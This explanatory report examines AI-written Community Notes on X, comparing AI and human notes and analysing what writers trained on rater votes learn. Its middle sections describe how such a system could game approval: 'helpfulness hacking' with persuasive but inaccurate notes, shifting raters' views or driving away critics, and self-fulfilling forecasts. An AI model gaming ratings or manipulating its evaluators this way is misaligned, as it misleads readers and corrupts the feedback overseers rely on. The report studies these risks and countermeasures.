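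X's program can't publish a note that raters reject, and they approve only about one in eleven of its notes. But raters have much less influence over which notes are proposed. On the 42% of noted posts where only AI had proposed a note, they could choose only between AI-written text and no note. X's software also selects which posts to write about, discards some drafts and withdraws some notes before voting is finished.

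### Why studies of AI notes disagree

In R Street's data, 18.0% of AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Li and Bakker found the opposite, with 13.1% of their AI writer's notes and 18.0% of human notes reaching that status. The two studies overlap in time and use the same public records, but they compare different notes.

R Street pooled all the notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. AI writers work from lists of flagged posts, while people can choose obscure posts that will never attract ten ratings. In about 18% of the human notes, the writer also judged the post not misleading, and AI writers can't submit notes of that kind. Li and Bakker instead compared AI and human notes on the same 1,597 posts, which their program had chosen and on which people had written 1,332 notes. People succeeded 18.0% of the time on these posts, twice their average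 in R Street's data and equal to the AI average there. Much of the AI advantage that R Street found may therefore come from which posts AI writers work on.

Li and Bakker's own comparison was also unfair to AI notes, because their AI writer usually posted later than people did. X showed the AI writer a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note immediately. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes are visible for longer and in more prominent positions, so they collect more ratings. The median human note had 51 ratings, and the median AI note had 22.

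Because X's formula lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, this first-mover effect can determine whether a note is published, even if later raters like it just as much. Suppose two notes have ratings that average 0.5 above the overall mean and don't divide the political camps. The one with 51 ratings scores 0.43 and clears the cutoff of 0.40, while the one with 22 ratings scores 0.36 and stays pending.

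When Li and Bakker compared only notes written within an hour of each other, the gap nearly disappeared, with 21.6% of AI notes and 22.8% of human notes reaching Helpful status. This comparison was small because only 12% of the AI notes had a human note close enough in time. The gap also closed among notes with at least 30 ratings, where 27.9% of AI notes and 27.0% of human notes reached Helpful status. In both comparisons, AI notes were less likely to end up Not Helpful.

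Delay had held back a university's AI writer in winter, but by June 2026 speed was an advantage for X's own Community Writer. On posts where both it and someone else had a surviving note, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time, and its notes came before those of other AI writers 95% of the time. Its access to the XXL list, where posts arrive early, helps it publish first.

R Street also proposed the Verdict Success Rate, a measure meant to capture quality better. It is the share of notes rated Helpful among those rated either Helpful or Not Helpful. AI scored 88.8% and people 68.5%. The measure doesn't penalize notes for a lack of raters, but it ignores notes still pending, which work out to about 80% of AI notes and 87% of human ones. A writer that avoids divisive subjects could score well because its notes rarely stay pending. R Street did find AI ahead in every subject it examined,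 including politics, where 15.8% of AI notes were rated Helpful, against 5.7% of human notes, although posts within a subject can differ just as much.

Individual ratings show more directly what people think of the notes. In Li and Bakker's data, 80% of left-leaning raters' votes on the average AI note were Helpful, compared with 68% on the average human note. The figures were 90% and 77% among neutral raters, and 73% and 67% among right-leaning raters. In their statistical model, a centrist rater rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. This advantage shrank toward both political extremes and reversed for raters further right than about 0.55 on X's viewpoint scale.

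The advantage is much smaller when the same person rates both the AI note and the human note on a post. The two ratings were equal in 71% of such comparisons, while the AI note was rated higher in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%. Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, and AI notes averaged 0.21, compared with 0.18 for human notes. These comparisons are still imperfect because someone who reads one note may judge the next by what they just learned, and every AI note is labeled as AI-written.

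Raters' stated reasons in Li and Bakker's test suggest that the AI notes' advantage came from sourcing and tone. Raters were more likely to praise an AI note's sources (58.2%, against 51.2% for human notes) and less likely to call it argumentative or biased (15.4%, against 22.3%). They also said more often that the note wasn't needed (36.6%, against 25.7%), often because the program had fact-checked a joke or an opinion. They called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% and 22.6% of the less favorable ratings), a difference that could easily be chance. The success rates in all these studies measure raters' approval and don't directly measure accuracy.

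Human writers' use of AI also complicates the comparison between AI and independent human judgment. Li and Bakker's program used Grok to gather evidence, although it didn't read existing notes and used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to write its text. Some human writers relied on Grok too, and 2.6% of the human notes linked to its account on X, more than linked to Reuters.

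## What a writer learns when ratings train it

Programs that write notes are trained on raters' votes on earlier notes, so they learn to write the kind of notes raters vote for. Raters vote for accurate notes, but also for notes that have a neutral tone, cite a familiar source or agree with what raters already believe, including beliefs they picked up from an AI.

### A reward made of simulated votes

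In their 2025 proposal for AI note writers, Li and colleagues adapted a method that developers already use to train chatbots on human preferences. The usual version relies on a small group of labelers who choose between pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF) uses the votes of the whole rating community instead. Real raters can't vote on every draft a model produces during training, so a second model, the reward model, predicts their votes:

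1. The writing model drafts a note on a post.
2. The reward model predicts how different types of rater would vote on the draft.
3. The bridging formula turns those predicted votes into an expected note intercept, the score that decides whether a real note gets published.
4. Training makes drafts with high expected intercepts more likely.

Because the reward is the intercept and not the share of Helpful votes, a draft that pleases only one political camp earns little.

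De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) had already built simulated raters of this kind in *Supernotes*. They trained a neural network on 2.1 million ratings to predict the probability of each possible vote from numerical summaries of the post and the note and only two numbers about the rater, leniency and position on the line of viewpoints. To score a draft, the system picks a random jury of raters, draws a vote for each one from those probabilities, and runs the votes through X's formula. On past posts with several notes, the jury's top choice matched the note real raters had scored highest 70% of the time, about twice the rate of random guessing.

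The system then wrote 100 drafts per post by merging pending notes, and kept the draft with the highest predicted score. In a survey experiment, 42 people preferred that draft to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. But the simulated raters never open a link, and De and colleagues left it to future work to check whether a note's sources support its claims.

The jury also selects drafts for how they present information. In a follow-up, people preferred the jury's choice to a random draft 61.5% of the time. When both drafts drew on the same source notes, people still preferred the jury's choice 59.1% of the time, although the margin of error reaches down to 50%, which would mean no preference.

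Every draft in the main experiment had a predicted score above 0.40, the cutoff for Helpful status, but the average score from real participants was 0.32. Some of that gap may come from the small number of ratings, about five per draft, and some may come from the selection itself, because the highest of 100 imperfect predictions is likely to be an overestimate. Training a writer against a reward model repeats this kind of selection many times, so the reward model's mistakes matter more in training than in a one-off test.

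Such mistakes are behind two of the risks that Li and colleagues named. The first is "helpfulness hacking," their term for writing persuasive but inaccurate notes. They expected it to grow as models improved, since a stronger model could assemble seemingly solid evidence for almost any claim. The second is that notes could converge on one bland style, which they suggested countering with an extra reward for new styles and framings. They also warned that many polished AI notes could change how people rate, so X might have to adjust its formula to keep polish from outweighing substance.

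### What X trained

Three members of X's Community Notes team, Brad Miller, Keith Coleman and Jay Baxter, helped write both the RLCF proposal and the 2026 paper on the Community Writer. The Community Writer broadly follows the proposal, but Miller and colleagues don't name the algorithm X used to train CN Grok on notes people had found helpful, so it may not strictly be RLCF.

The Helpfulness Rejector also learned from Community Notes data, so one model trained on approval writes the note and another checks it. If both have learned that raters like notes with a government source, the filter may pass a note that misrepresents that source. The Helpfulness Rejector can search the web, so it could catch the error, but it is trained to predict the note's status. The Screenshot Rejector, which handles posts with images or video, is the only filter designed specifically to compare a note with its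 sources.

The Recent Context Rejector, which compares drafts with the Community Writer's latest successes and failures, adapts to the crowd without retraining. In June 2026, the Community Writer had notes rated Helpful on about 130 posts a day, so the 100 successes in the filter's prompt covered less than a day. Those examples kept changing even while X had frozen the program's models. If raters' views shifted on Monday, the filter could be judging drafts by the new views on Tuesday. Its instructions limit this effect, since it should reject only drafts that repeat a specific, identifiable mistake.

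### Three things a vote can reward

A developer who trains a writer on ratings might hope to improve any of three things:

- **Accuracy:** whether the note is true and its sources support it.
- **Approval by the present crowd:** how people would vote with the views they hold now, before the AI changes them.
- **Approval by an influenced crowd:** how people vote after the AI's answers and earlier notes have affected them.

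These often coincide, but they don't have to. The invented figures below show three drafts for the same post.

| Draft | Accurate? | Helpful votes before AI influence | Helpful votes after raters read Grok's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a caveat | Yes | 70% | 65% |
| Smooth, but overstates its source | No | 80% | 75% |
| Repeats a mistake from Grok's replies | No | 50% | 85% |

Each target favors a different draft. The votes X collects under a post where Grok has already replied correspond to the last column, or to a mixture of the last two if only some raters read the reply. Bobek and colleagues found that such posts were already common in spring 2025. The ratings behind *Supernotes* date from before Grok answered questions in public replies, so they are a better guide to the middle column. None of these votes measures accuracy directly.

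### Faulty health notes that raters approved

In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested how far approval and accuracy diverge on health topics, using 634 English-language notes that raters had found Helpful and 634 they had found Not Helpful. Each note had to pass three checks in order. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged whether the cited evidence was relevant, then whether the note represented it correctly. Finally, a smaller model trained on raters' verdicts judged whether the note was helpful.

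| Share of notes that passed | Rated Helpful by the crowd | Rated Not Helpful by the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 89.3% | 71.5% |
| Relevance and correctness | 75.2% | 44.3% |
| All three checks | 73.2% | 5.5% |

About a quarter of the notes the crowd had approved failed on relevance or correctness. One note responded to a claim that 90% of vaccinated people had an irreversible heart condition, but cited a general page about heart disease that didn't mention the vaccines. Two human experts reviewed the 89 approved notes that had relevant sources but failed on correctness. They found unsupported claims, misread sources and overly broad conclusions.

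Wu and colleagues conclude that voters often mistake fluent style for accuracy. Voters did approve faulty notes, but the study didn't vary style while holding accuracy constant, so this explanation is an inference. Voters may not have opened the links, or they may have known that the post was false and accepted a badly sourced note that said so. The *Supernotes* follow-up comes closer to testing style directly, and it found a modest effect.

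A note can also be faulty in this study without being false. It can correctly say that a vaccine claim is baseless but cite the wrong page. This helps explain why the result doesn't contradict the high accuracy of COVID-19 notes in the JAMA study. Laprevotte also cites research in which professional fact-checkers and Birdwatch notes agreed far more often than they disagreed. GPT-4.1's judgments could contain errors too, since the experts reviewed only some of the failures.

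Correct notes were much more common among those the crowd approved, so its votes did carry information about accuracy. Wu and colleagues started from 3,713 health notes with a verdict, of which 2,971 were Helpful. If the sample's pass rates held for all of them, raters approved about 87% of the correct notes and 64% of the faulty ones. A writer trained on these verdicts would be rewarded more often for correct notes, but it would still be rewarded for most of its faulty notes that reached a verdict.

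Raters can recognize a reputable source more easily than they can check whether it supports a claim. In Li and Bakker's field test, the AI notes cited outlets with better records for factual reporting (averaging 3.48 on a 0–5 scale, against 3.21 for human notes). Raters gave the AI notes more credit for sourcing, but not for accuracy. A writer trained on such votes could learn to cite outlets like Reuters faster than it learns to represent their reporting correctly.

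Rewarding polish is dangerous when accuracy isn't checked, but the two can also improve together. When OpenAI's o3 model found its own evidence for the posts with approved notes, 94.2% of its notes passed GPT-4.1's checks for relevance and correctness, compared with 75.2% of the human notes. GPT-4.1 may favor text written by a similar model, but the difference is large.

### Feedback in words

Grok starts drafting a Collaborative Note when a top writer flags a post, and raters can explain in words what is wrong with the draft. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers every such note up to May 5, 2026, with 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts and 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

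They used GPT-5.5 to sort 10,458 suggestions by purpose and a Grok model to judge whether the next version had adopted them. About 40% of suggestions disputed a factual claim, and 21% were about whether the post needed a note at all. Almost half contained nothing that could be verified. The system adopted 37.7% of criticisms of sources and 31.3% of editorial suggestions, but only 1.2% of value judgments and 4% of objections to using AI.

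The final versions scored significantly higher than the first drafts, though scores often fell between versions. Notes with seven or more versions gained the most. Some of this improvement may not be real. A draft that scores badly by chance will tend to do better next time, whatever changes Grok makes, and the system is quickest to replace drafts rated Not Helpful. The raters also change, since only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second.

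De and colleagues also examined 285 revisions that had adopted at least one suggestion. Adopting a suggestion that disputed a claim was associated with a gain of 0.085 in the note's score, and adopting an editorial suggestion with a gain of 0.081. Both are sizable against a cutoff of 0.40. Adopting criticism of sources had no statistically significant effect, even though Grok adopted it most often. With so few revisions, a real effect could have gone undetected, but one would expect this pattern if raters reward better wording more reliably than better sourcing.

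Collaborative Notes reached Helpful status 1.8% of the time, compared with 14.1% for other AI notes and 9.0% for human notes. If the 1.8% figure counts each version of a note separately, the share of posts with a successful note could be as high as about 3.3%.

The main problem was a shortage of raters. The median Collaborative Note had five raters, counting everyone who rated any version, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. X treats each version as a new note, so each new version's ratings start from zero. In the earlier simplified scoring example, where the overall mean is 0.2, five unanimous Helpful votes would give a score of only 0.29. At least half of the Collaborative Notes therefore had little chance of a high score, however good they were.

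The raters were also more active and more polarized than people rating other notes. They had cast 936 ratings each on average, compared with 252. Revisions that used suggestions from the most partisan raters improved less. Of the posts, 76.5% had no other proposed note, which may mean that they were harder to correct or that fewer people saw them.

The low success rate therefore shows how narrow the group supplying written feedback was, not that such feedback fails to improve notes. People who object to AI can vote against a draft, but their suggestions rarely change the text. If they stop taking part, the remaining raters will be friendlier to later drafts, and approval will rise without any improvement in the notes.

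### How a system can gain by changing its crowd

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this problem in general. A news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by modelling its users better or by making them more predictable. It might do the latter by changing what users like or by driving away those who are hard to predict. For a note writer, the equivalents are changing raters' minds and changing who rates.

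A system can have an incentive to make its future data easier without acting on that incentive. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learning method wouldn't find it even with unlimited training. Ordinary training often hides this one because it adjusts a model using the error on current data and doesn't reward the model for making future data easier.

They built a small prediction problem to test when the incentive stays hidden. A program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the honest prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. If each number has a variance of 1, honest predictions give an average squared error of 2 per round. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the first number gives an error of about 1.25 on that number and none on the other, so the program lowers its total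 error by making a worse prediction for the first number.

Programs didn't learn to change their future data under standard training, but they often did under population-based training, especially with large populations. This method trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happen to change their future data get better scores and survive, even though none is trying to.

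In a second test, a program played a game against its own previous move. Defecting always raised its immediate reward by half a point and lowered its reward in the next round by a full point. Q-learning, a standard training method, was set to ignore future rewards and should have learned to defect, but in three of five runs it mostly cooperated. Because the program usually repeated its last move, cooperation tended to coincide with high rewards from earlier cooperation, and the method attributed those rewards to the current move. A note writer retrained on its own record could make a similar error. If a certain tone had slowly made raters friendlier, notes in that tone would coincide with friendly ratings, and training would favor the tone.

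In a simulated news service, population-based training produced recommenders that were more accurate and also changed users' interests more. The simulation assumed that recommendations change users, so it does not show how strongly real people respond. Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the programs among separate copies of the environment, so that each program's influence benefited the next program in that copy. This worked in the two small tests but not in the news service.

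How much of this applies to X depends on how X trains and selects its models. If CN Grok learned only from a fixed model of past raters, no real person read what it wrote during training, so training couldn't reward it for changing people. It could still have learned to write notes that persuade readers, because such notes won votes in the past. Its influence on later votes would affect training once X collected new ratings and trained it again.

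Ratings can also shape a writer through selection between versions. If X keeps whichever of its experimental accounts have the best hit rates, it is doing something similar to population-based training by hand. The effect is weaker in Community Notes because all the accounts share the same raters, so a version that made raters more lenient would help its rivals too. But sharing raters doesn't offer this protection if raters come to prefer one version's style, or if X compares a new version with last year's results, when raters were less lenient.

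### When the best-scoring forecast is wrong

Forecasting systems can have a similar incentive. A *proper scoring rule*, such as squared error, grades forecasts so that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting its true belief. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) showed that this guarantee generally fails when the forecast affects the outcome. The paper calls a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is known.

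The biased coin discussed earlier is one such case, with an honest forecast of 75% and a best-scoring forecast of about 83%. When the outcome responds in a straight line, with feedback strength b below one half, and the best forecast isn't at 0% or 100%, the size of the error follows a simple rule:

**forecast − actual chance = b × (forecast − 50%)**

For the coin, b is 0.2 and the forecast is 33 points above 50%, so it overstates the chance of heads by about 7 points. Once b exceeds one half, the best-scoring forecast is complete certainty. Suppose an AI tells raters how likely a note is to reach Helpful status, b is 0.8, and the honest forecast is 60%. Announcing 60% gives an expected squared error of 0.24. If the AI announces 100% instead, the note's chance rises to 92% and the expected error falls to 0.08, because the announcement pushes the crowd toward a result that is easier to predict.

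A forecaster can have this incentive even when it gives only honest answers. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate once readers had reacted to it. Under squared error, 10% and 90% score equally well, and both score much better than 60%. The AI would therefore prefer a fairly certain outcome but be indifferent to whether the bank survived or failed.

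Changing the scoring rule helps only a little. For questions with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired, but the stakes then vary enormously from one probability to another. With three or more outcomes, as with a note's three possible statuses, no proper scoring rule can guarantee this. In 948 random simulations with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast under squared error was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the actual probabilities. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, where, roughly, a forecaster that makes the world more predictable helps its rivals as much as itself.

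Repeated retraining avoids the incentive because it fits each new forecast to the crowd's latest response as if that response were fixed. Any stable point it reaches is an honest forecast, and if there are several, it doesn't select among them by score.

X doesn't show raters its predictions of a note's status, so these results don't apply directly to the Helpfulness Rejector. They would apply more closely to Grok's public verdicts if X rewarded Grok for matching the crowd's later decision.

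### Rewarding only the answers nobody saw

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove the incentive altogether. An oracle, in this field, is an AI that only answers questions. Their *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only on the occasions when nobody reads its answer. A random process hides a small share of answers, an event they call an erasure. An automatic system waits for the real outcome and grades the hidden answer. If people do see the answer, the reward is zero, whatever happens next:

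**reward = I × S(F, o)**

Here, I is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the real outcome, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. Since a hidden answer can't influence anyone, the oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which no path leads from the actual world to the reward.

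Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Each company earned a fixed amount if the forecast was hidden, and 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast if it was public. A company that would earn 6 on its own earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but never on public ones. For this company, a public forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but the design does not reward the network for finding it.

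The design also needs a lot of data, because the oracle learns only from hidden answers. If X hid 1% of an AI's verdicts, the AI could learn from only one question in 100, and users would get no answer to that question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only inside the AI's own planning model. Users would still get every answer, but those answers would depend on how well the AI could model a crowd that hadn't seen them.

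For Community Notes, the method suits verdicts better than notes. X could hide Grok's opinion of a post and reward Grok for predicting what raters decided without seeing it. People can't rate a note that is hidden from them, so X could instead withhold the AI's note on some posts and check whether human contributors reached the same conclusion on their own.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that if the operator hides one oracle's answer and then asks a second oracle the same question, the first may predict a world shaped by the second's answer. On X, withholding the Community Writer's note would therefore not reveal the crowd's independent view if Grok's reply were still visible under the post.

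Even a perfect version would teach the AI what an uninfluenced crowd would decide, which can still be wrong. It would also remove only the reward for influencing people, and readers would still react to the answers they saw.

### Whether a note writer has done this

No published study has found a note writer changing raters' views to earn better ratings. The evidence for this behavior comes from mathematics and small simulations. Miller and colleagues do not report testing whether the Community Writer's notes affect how people vote on later notes.

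A rising hit rate could also come from better notes, easier posts or the departure of critical raters, so it wouldn't be conclusive. A convincing study would have to show that seeing the AI's notes changed raters' later votes, and that training favored the AI's behavior because of that change.

X may already have data that could show whether training on ratings raises approval more than accuracy. On the random 10% of posts, the Community Writer could submit notes from both general-purpose Grok and CN Grok. Experts could check both models' notes for accuracy without knowing which model wrote them, then compare the results with the crowd's votes. If CN Grok's notes won more votes but were no more accurate, its training would have improved its appeal to raters but not its reliability. Miller and colleagues' published results combine the two models.

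## Whether AI answers sway the people who vote

Experiments show that people often change their judgments after seeing an AI's answer, even when the answer is wrong. The fifth link of the loop is whether this happens to Community Notes raters who have read Grok's reply under a post, which nobody appears to have tested. Even small shifts could matter, because many raters swayed in the same direction provide less information than their number suggests.

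### What ten raters are worth

A crowd can be more accurate than its members because people make different mistakes. Averaging their answers cancels errors that are partly independent and preserves what people have correctly perceived in common (Douven, 2026, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*). It also preserves any mistake that everyone makes.

The *effective sample size*, a formula from survey statistics, measures the loss. Suppose n raters make errors of the same typical size, and ρ is the average correlation between two raters' errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The variance of the crowd's average error is then (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times that of a single rater. With m fully independent raters it would be 1/m times. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent raters that the crowd is worth:

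**m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

Ten raters with an error correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.7 independent raters (10/3.7). The table also includes 22 and 51 raters, the median numbers of ratings on AI and human notes in Li and Bakker's field test.

| Raters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 22 | 22 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| 51 | 51 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 |

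If the correlation between ratings is 0.3, going from 22 ratings to 51 adds the equivalent of less than a fifth of an independent rater. But X's formula shrinks a note's score less when the note has more ratings, whether or not those ratings are independent.

Correlated votes are a problem only when the raters' errors are correlated. If raters all approve a good note because each of them has checked its sources, their agreement does no harm.

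In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth only 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, while the predicted figure for independent votes was 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The corresponding figure for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three datasets.

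### When both camps ask the same chatbot

The bridging algorithm gives weight to agreement between people who usually disagree, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. If people on both sides have consulted Grok, they may repeat the same mistake from Grok, and their agreement may reflect only the chatbot's judgment. The algorithm uses only ratings, so it can't distinguish this from independent agreement.

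No study appears to have tested this argument on Community Notes. The effective sample size shows how large the effect could be. Suppose five raters come from each camp, and errors within a camp have a correlation of 0.4.

| Error correlation between camps | Ten raters are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 independent raters |
| 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 |

Ten raters from a single camp would also provide only as much information as 2.2 independent raters. When errors are as strongly correlated between the camps as within them, requiring support from both camps adds no information.

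The argument depends on both camps using an AI and trusting it to a similar degree. The best evidence on this comes from X users in general.

### Who asks Grok and who believes it

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that X users made to two AI bots, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events.

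People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

For a sample of 100 posts, Renault and colleagues compared the bots' ratings with those of human fact-checkers:

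| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok on X and fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity on X and fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Fact-checkers with one another | 64.0% |

Both bots agreed with the fact-checkers significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another, though the fact-checkers' 64% agreement is a modest standard. When the researchers used versions of Grok that developers access directly, agreement was higher and didn't differ significantly from the rate among fact-checkers. The weaker result therefore seems to come partly from how Grok worked on X in 2025, not only from the underlying model. Grok may have improved since then.

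Renault and colleagues ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States. Seeing an AI fact-check changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks have in earlier studies. When participants knew which AI had written the fact-check, their responses to Grok differed by party, but their responses to Perplexity did not.

That difference matters because the bridging algorithm can filter out an AI's influence when the two camps disagree about the AI, but not when both trust it. An AI answer may therefore be more likely to raise a note's score when someone repeats it without naming the source. However, the participants were judging claims, and they may react differently when rating notes.

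The two camps could also pick up the same error from different chatbots. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models together were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

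Grok and Perplexity look less alike on X. In Renault and colleagues' data, they gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts both had checked, and on 13.6% one rated the claim true and the other false. Some of this disagreement may come from the sources each bot retrieved or how users worded their questions. The disagreement suggests that asking a second bot can reveal a problem, but it doesn't show how often both bots make the same mistake.

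### Judging claims with help from an AI

An AI that is usually right doesn't necessarily make its users more accurate. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed people political headlines, some with fact-checks from ChatGPT. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks written by humans did.

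Part of the harm came from ChatGPT's mistakes. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when ChatGPT was unsure about them. DeVerna also told PsyPost, in *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, that some people who chose to read ChatGPT's accurate verdicts on false headlines may have ignored those verdicts.

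DeVerna and colleagues tested a version of ChatGPT that is long out of date, which may explain why they found no benefit and Renault and colleagues did. But better models can also mislead people more effectively. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to an AI instructed to argue for or against it. The AI could raise belief as well as lower it. Grok isn't instructed to argue a side when it answers "is this true?", so these experiments show how much a conversation can change people's beliefs, but not how often Grok misleads them.

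### Learning an AI's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) built a complete loop in the laboratory. Fifty people glimpsed groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

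The network exaggerated the lean because the human answers were noisy. When the training labels were accurate and leaned 3 points toward "sad," the network reproduced the 3-point lean. When the labels were random but had the same lean, it classified every group as sad, because the lean was the only pattern to learn. A model trained on inconsistent votes about notes could similarly turn a slight preference into a strong one.

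Another group of people then judged new faces, saw the network's answer and had a chance to change their own. They chose "sad" 49.9% of the time before they saw any of the network's answers and 61.4% of the time by the last block of trials. These figures count only the answers they gave before seeing the network's answer to the same face, so they had learned the bias and weren't just copying. People who saw other humans' answers showed no such shift.

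Glickman and Sharot also varied what they told participants about the source of the answers. The table gives the share of disagreements in which participants changed their minds.

| Actual source | Described as an AI | Described as a person |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| Person | 31.8% | 11.3% |

What people were told about an answer's source had a larger effect than its actual source. On this neutral task, describing an answer as AI-generated made people defer to it more. Renault and colleagues' results suggest that naming a politically charged bot can instead divide people. Labeling AI text may therefore not reliably reduce its influence.

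In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. After working with an algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points, people overstated it by 2.7 points on their own, up from 0.6. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but Glickman and Sharot measured the same amount of influence from both. Asking raters whether Grok affected their votes would therefore be a poor test of its influence.

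A similar effect appears in judgments about people. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, simulated AI recommendations either reinforced or challenged gender stereotypes, and participants' choices shifted toward the recommendations they received. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with twice as many people per group.

### How strong the effect could be on X

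These experiments allow a rough estimate of feedback strength, or how closely the crowd follows the AI. If every rater saw Grok's verdict and a third of those who disagreed switched to it, as in the face experiment, feedback strength would be about 0.33. A small error that recurred at each retraining would then eventually grow by half. If only one rater in five saw the verdict, feedback strength would be about 0.07 and the error would grow by 7%.

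Both figures could be far off. People who see faces for half a second have little reason to trust their own answer, whereas a contributor may know a lot about the subject of a post or hold strong political views. On the other hand, participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and a contributor who reads Grok first may never form an independent opinion.

There also appears to be no published count of the raters who consult Grok. Outsiders can't easily make one from public data, because contributors rate under aliases and may ask an AI in private. X could match its own records of ratings and Grok use.

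Some indirect evidence bears on how often raters see AI answers. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues report in *Grok in the Wild* that millions of people call on Grok on X each week. But in Bobek and colleagues' data from spring 2025, the median Grok reply got only 44 views, and 76.8% of the people who prompted it did so just once. Someone had usually asked Grok about a post before a Helpful note appeared there, so raters often could have read an AI answer first. Bobek and colleagues think most contributors probably don't notice these replies. Contributors might still see more of them than ordinary users do, because they look for doubtful posts.

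Contributors may be most tempted to rely on an AI when a claim is hard to check. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) reports that when claims were harder to fact-check, raters were more likely to complain that a note missed key points, but no more likely to call it incorrect or poorly sourced. A confident chatbot answer could seem to fill such gaps, though whether raters use it that way is untested.

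The closest field test comes from Metaculus, a site where volunteers estimate the chance of future events. For 179 questions, Spiro compared the crowd's forecasts from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with those from after February 1, 2023. The forecasts had moved toward what language models would predict, but also toward the truth. After accounting for the shift toward the truth, Spiro estimated that the crowd had closed only 2.3% of the gap between its earlier forecast and the models'. With the margin of error, the estimate ranged from −2.7% to 7.3%, so the true effect could be zero.

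The study is weak evidence that AI doesn't affect crowds. It had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and ChatGPT had been public for barely two months when the second period began. The models that Spiro used to calculate the gap didn't exist yet. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than those models, so they had good reason to ignore them, but raters who are less sure of themselves might not ignore AI answers.

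### Following earlier votes

People influenced one another's votes long before chatbots. In the classic experiment, reported in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a social news site an artificial first vote. An initial upvote made later positive votes 32% more likely and raised the comment's final score by 25% on average. An initial downvote had no such lasting effect because other users corrected it. The size of the herding effect depended on the topic and on whether voters saw the opinions of friends or enemies.

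This result is convincing because the early upvotes were randomly assigned. Otherwise, the comments that got them might simply have been better. For the same reason, a correlation between Grok's verdicts and notes' final statuses wouldn't prove that the verdicts influenced the statuses, since both may reflect the same facts.

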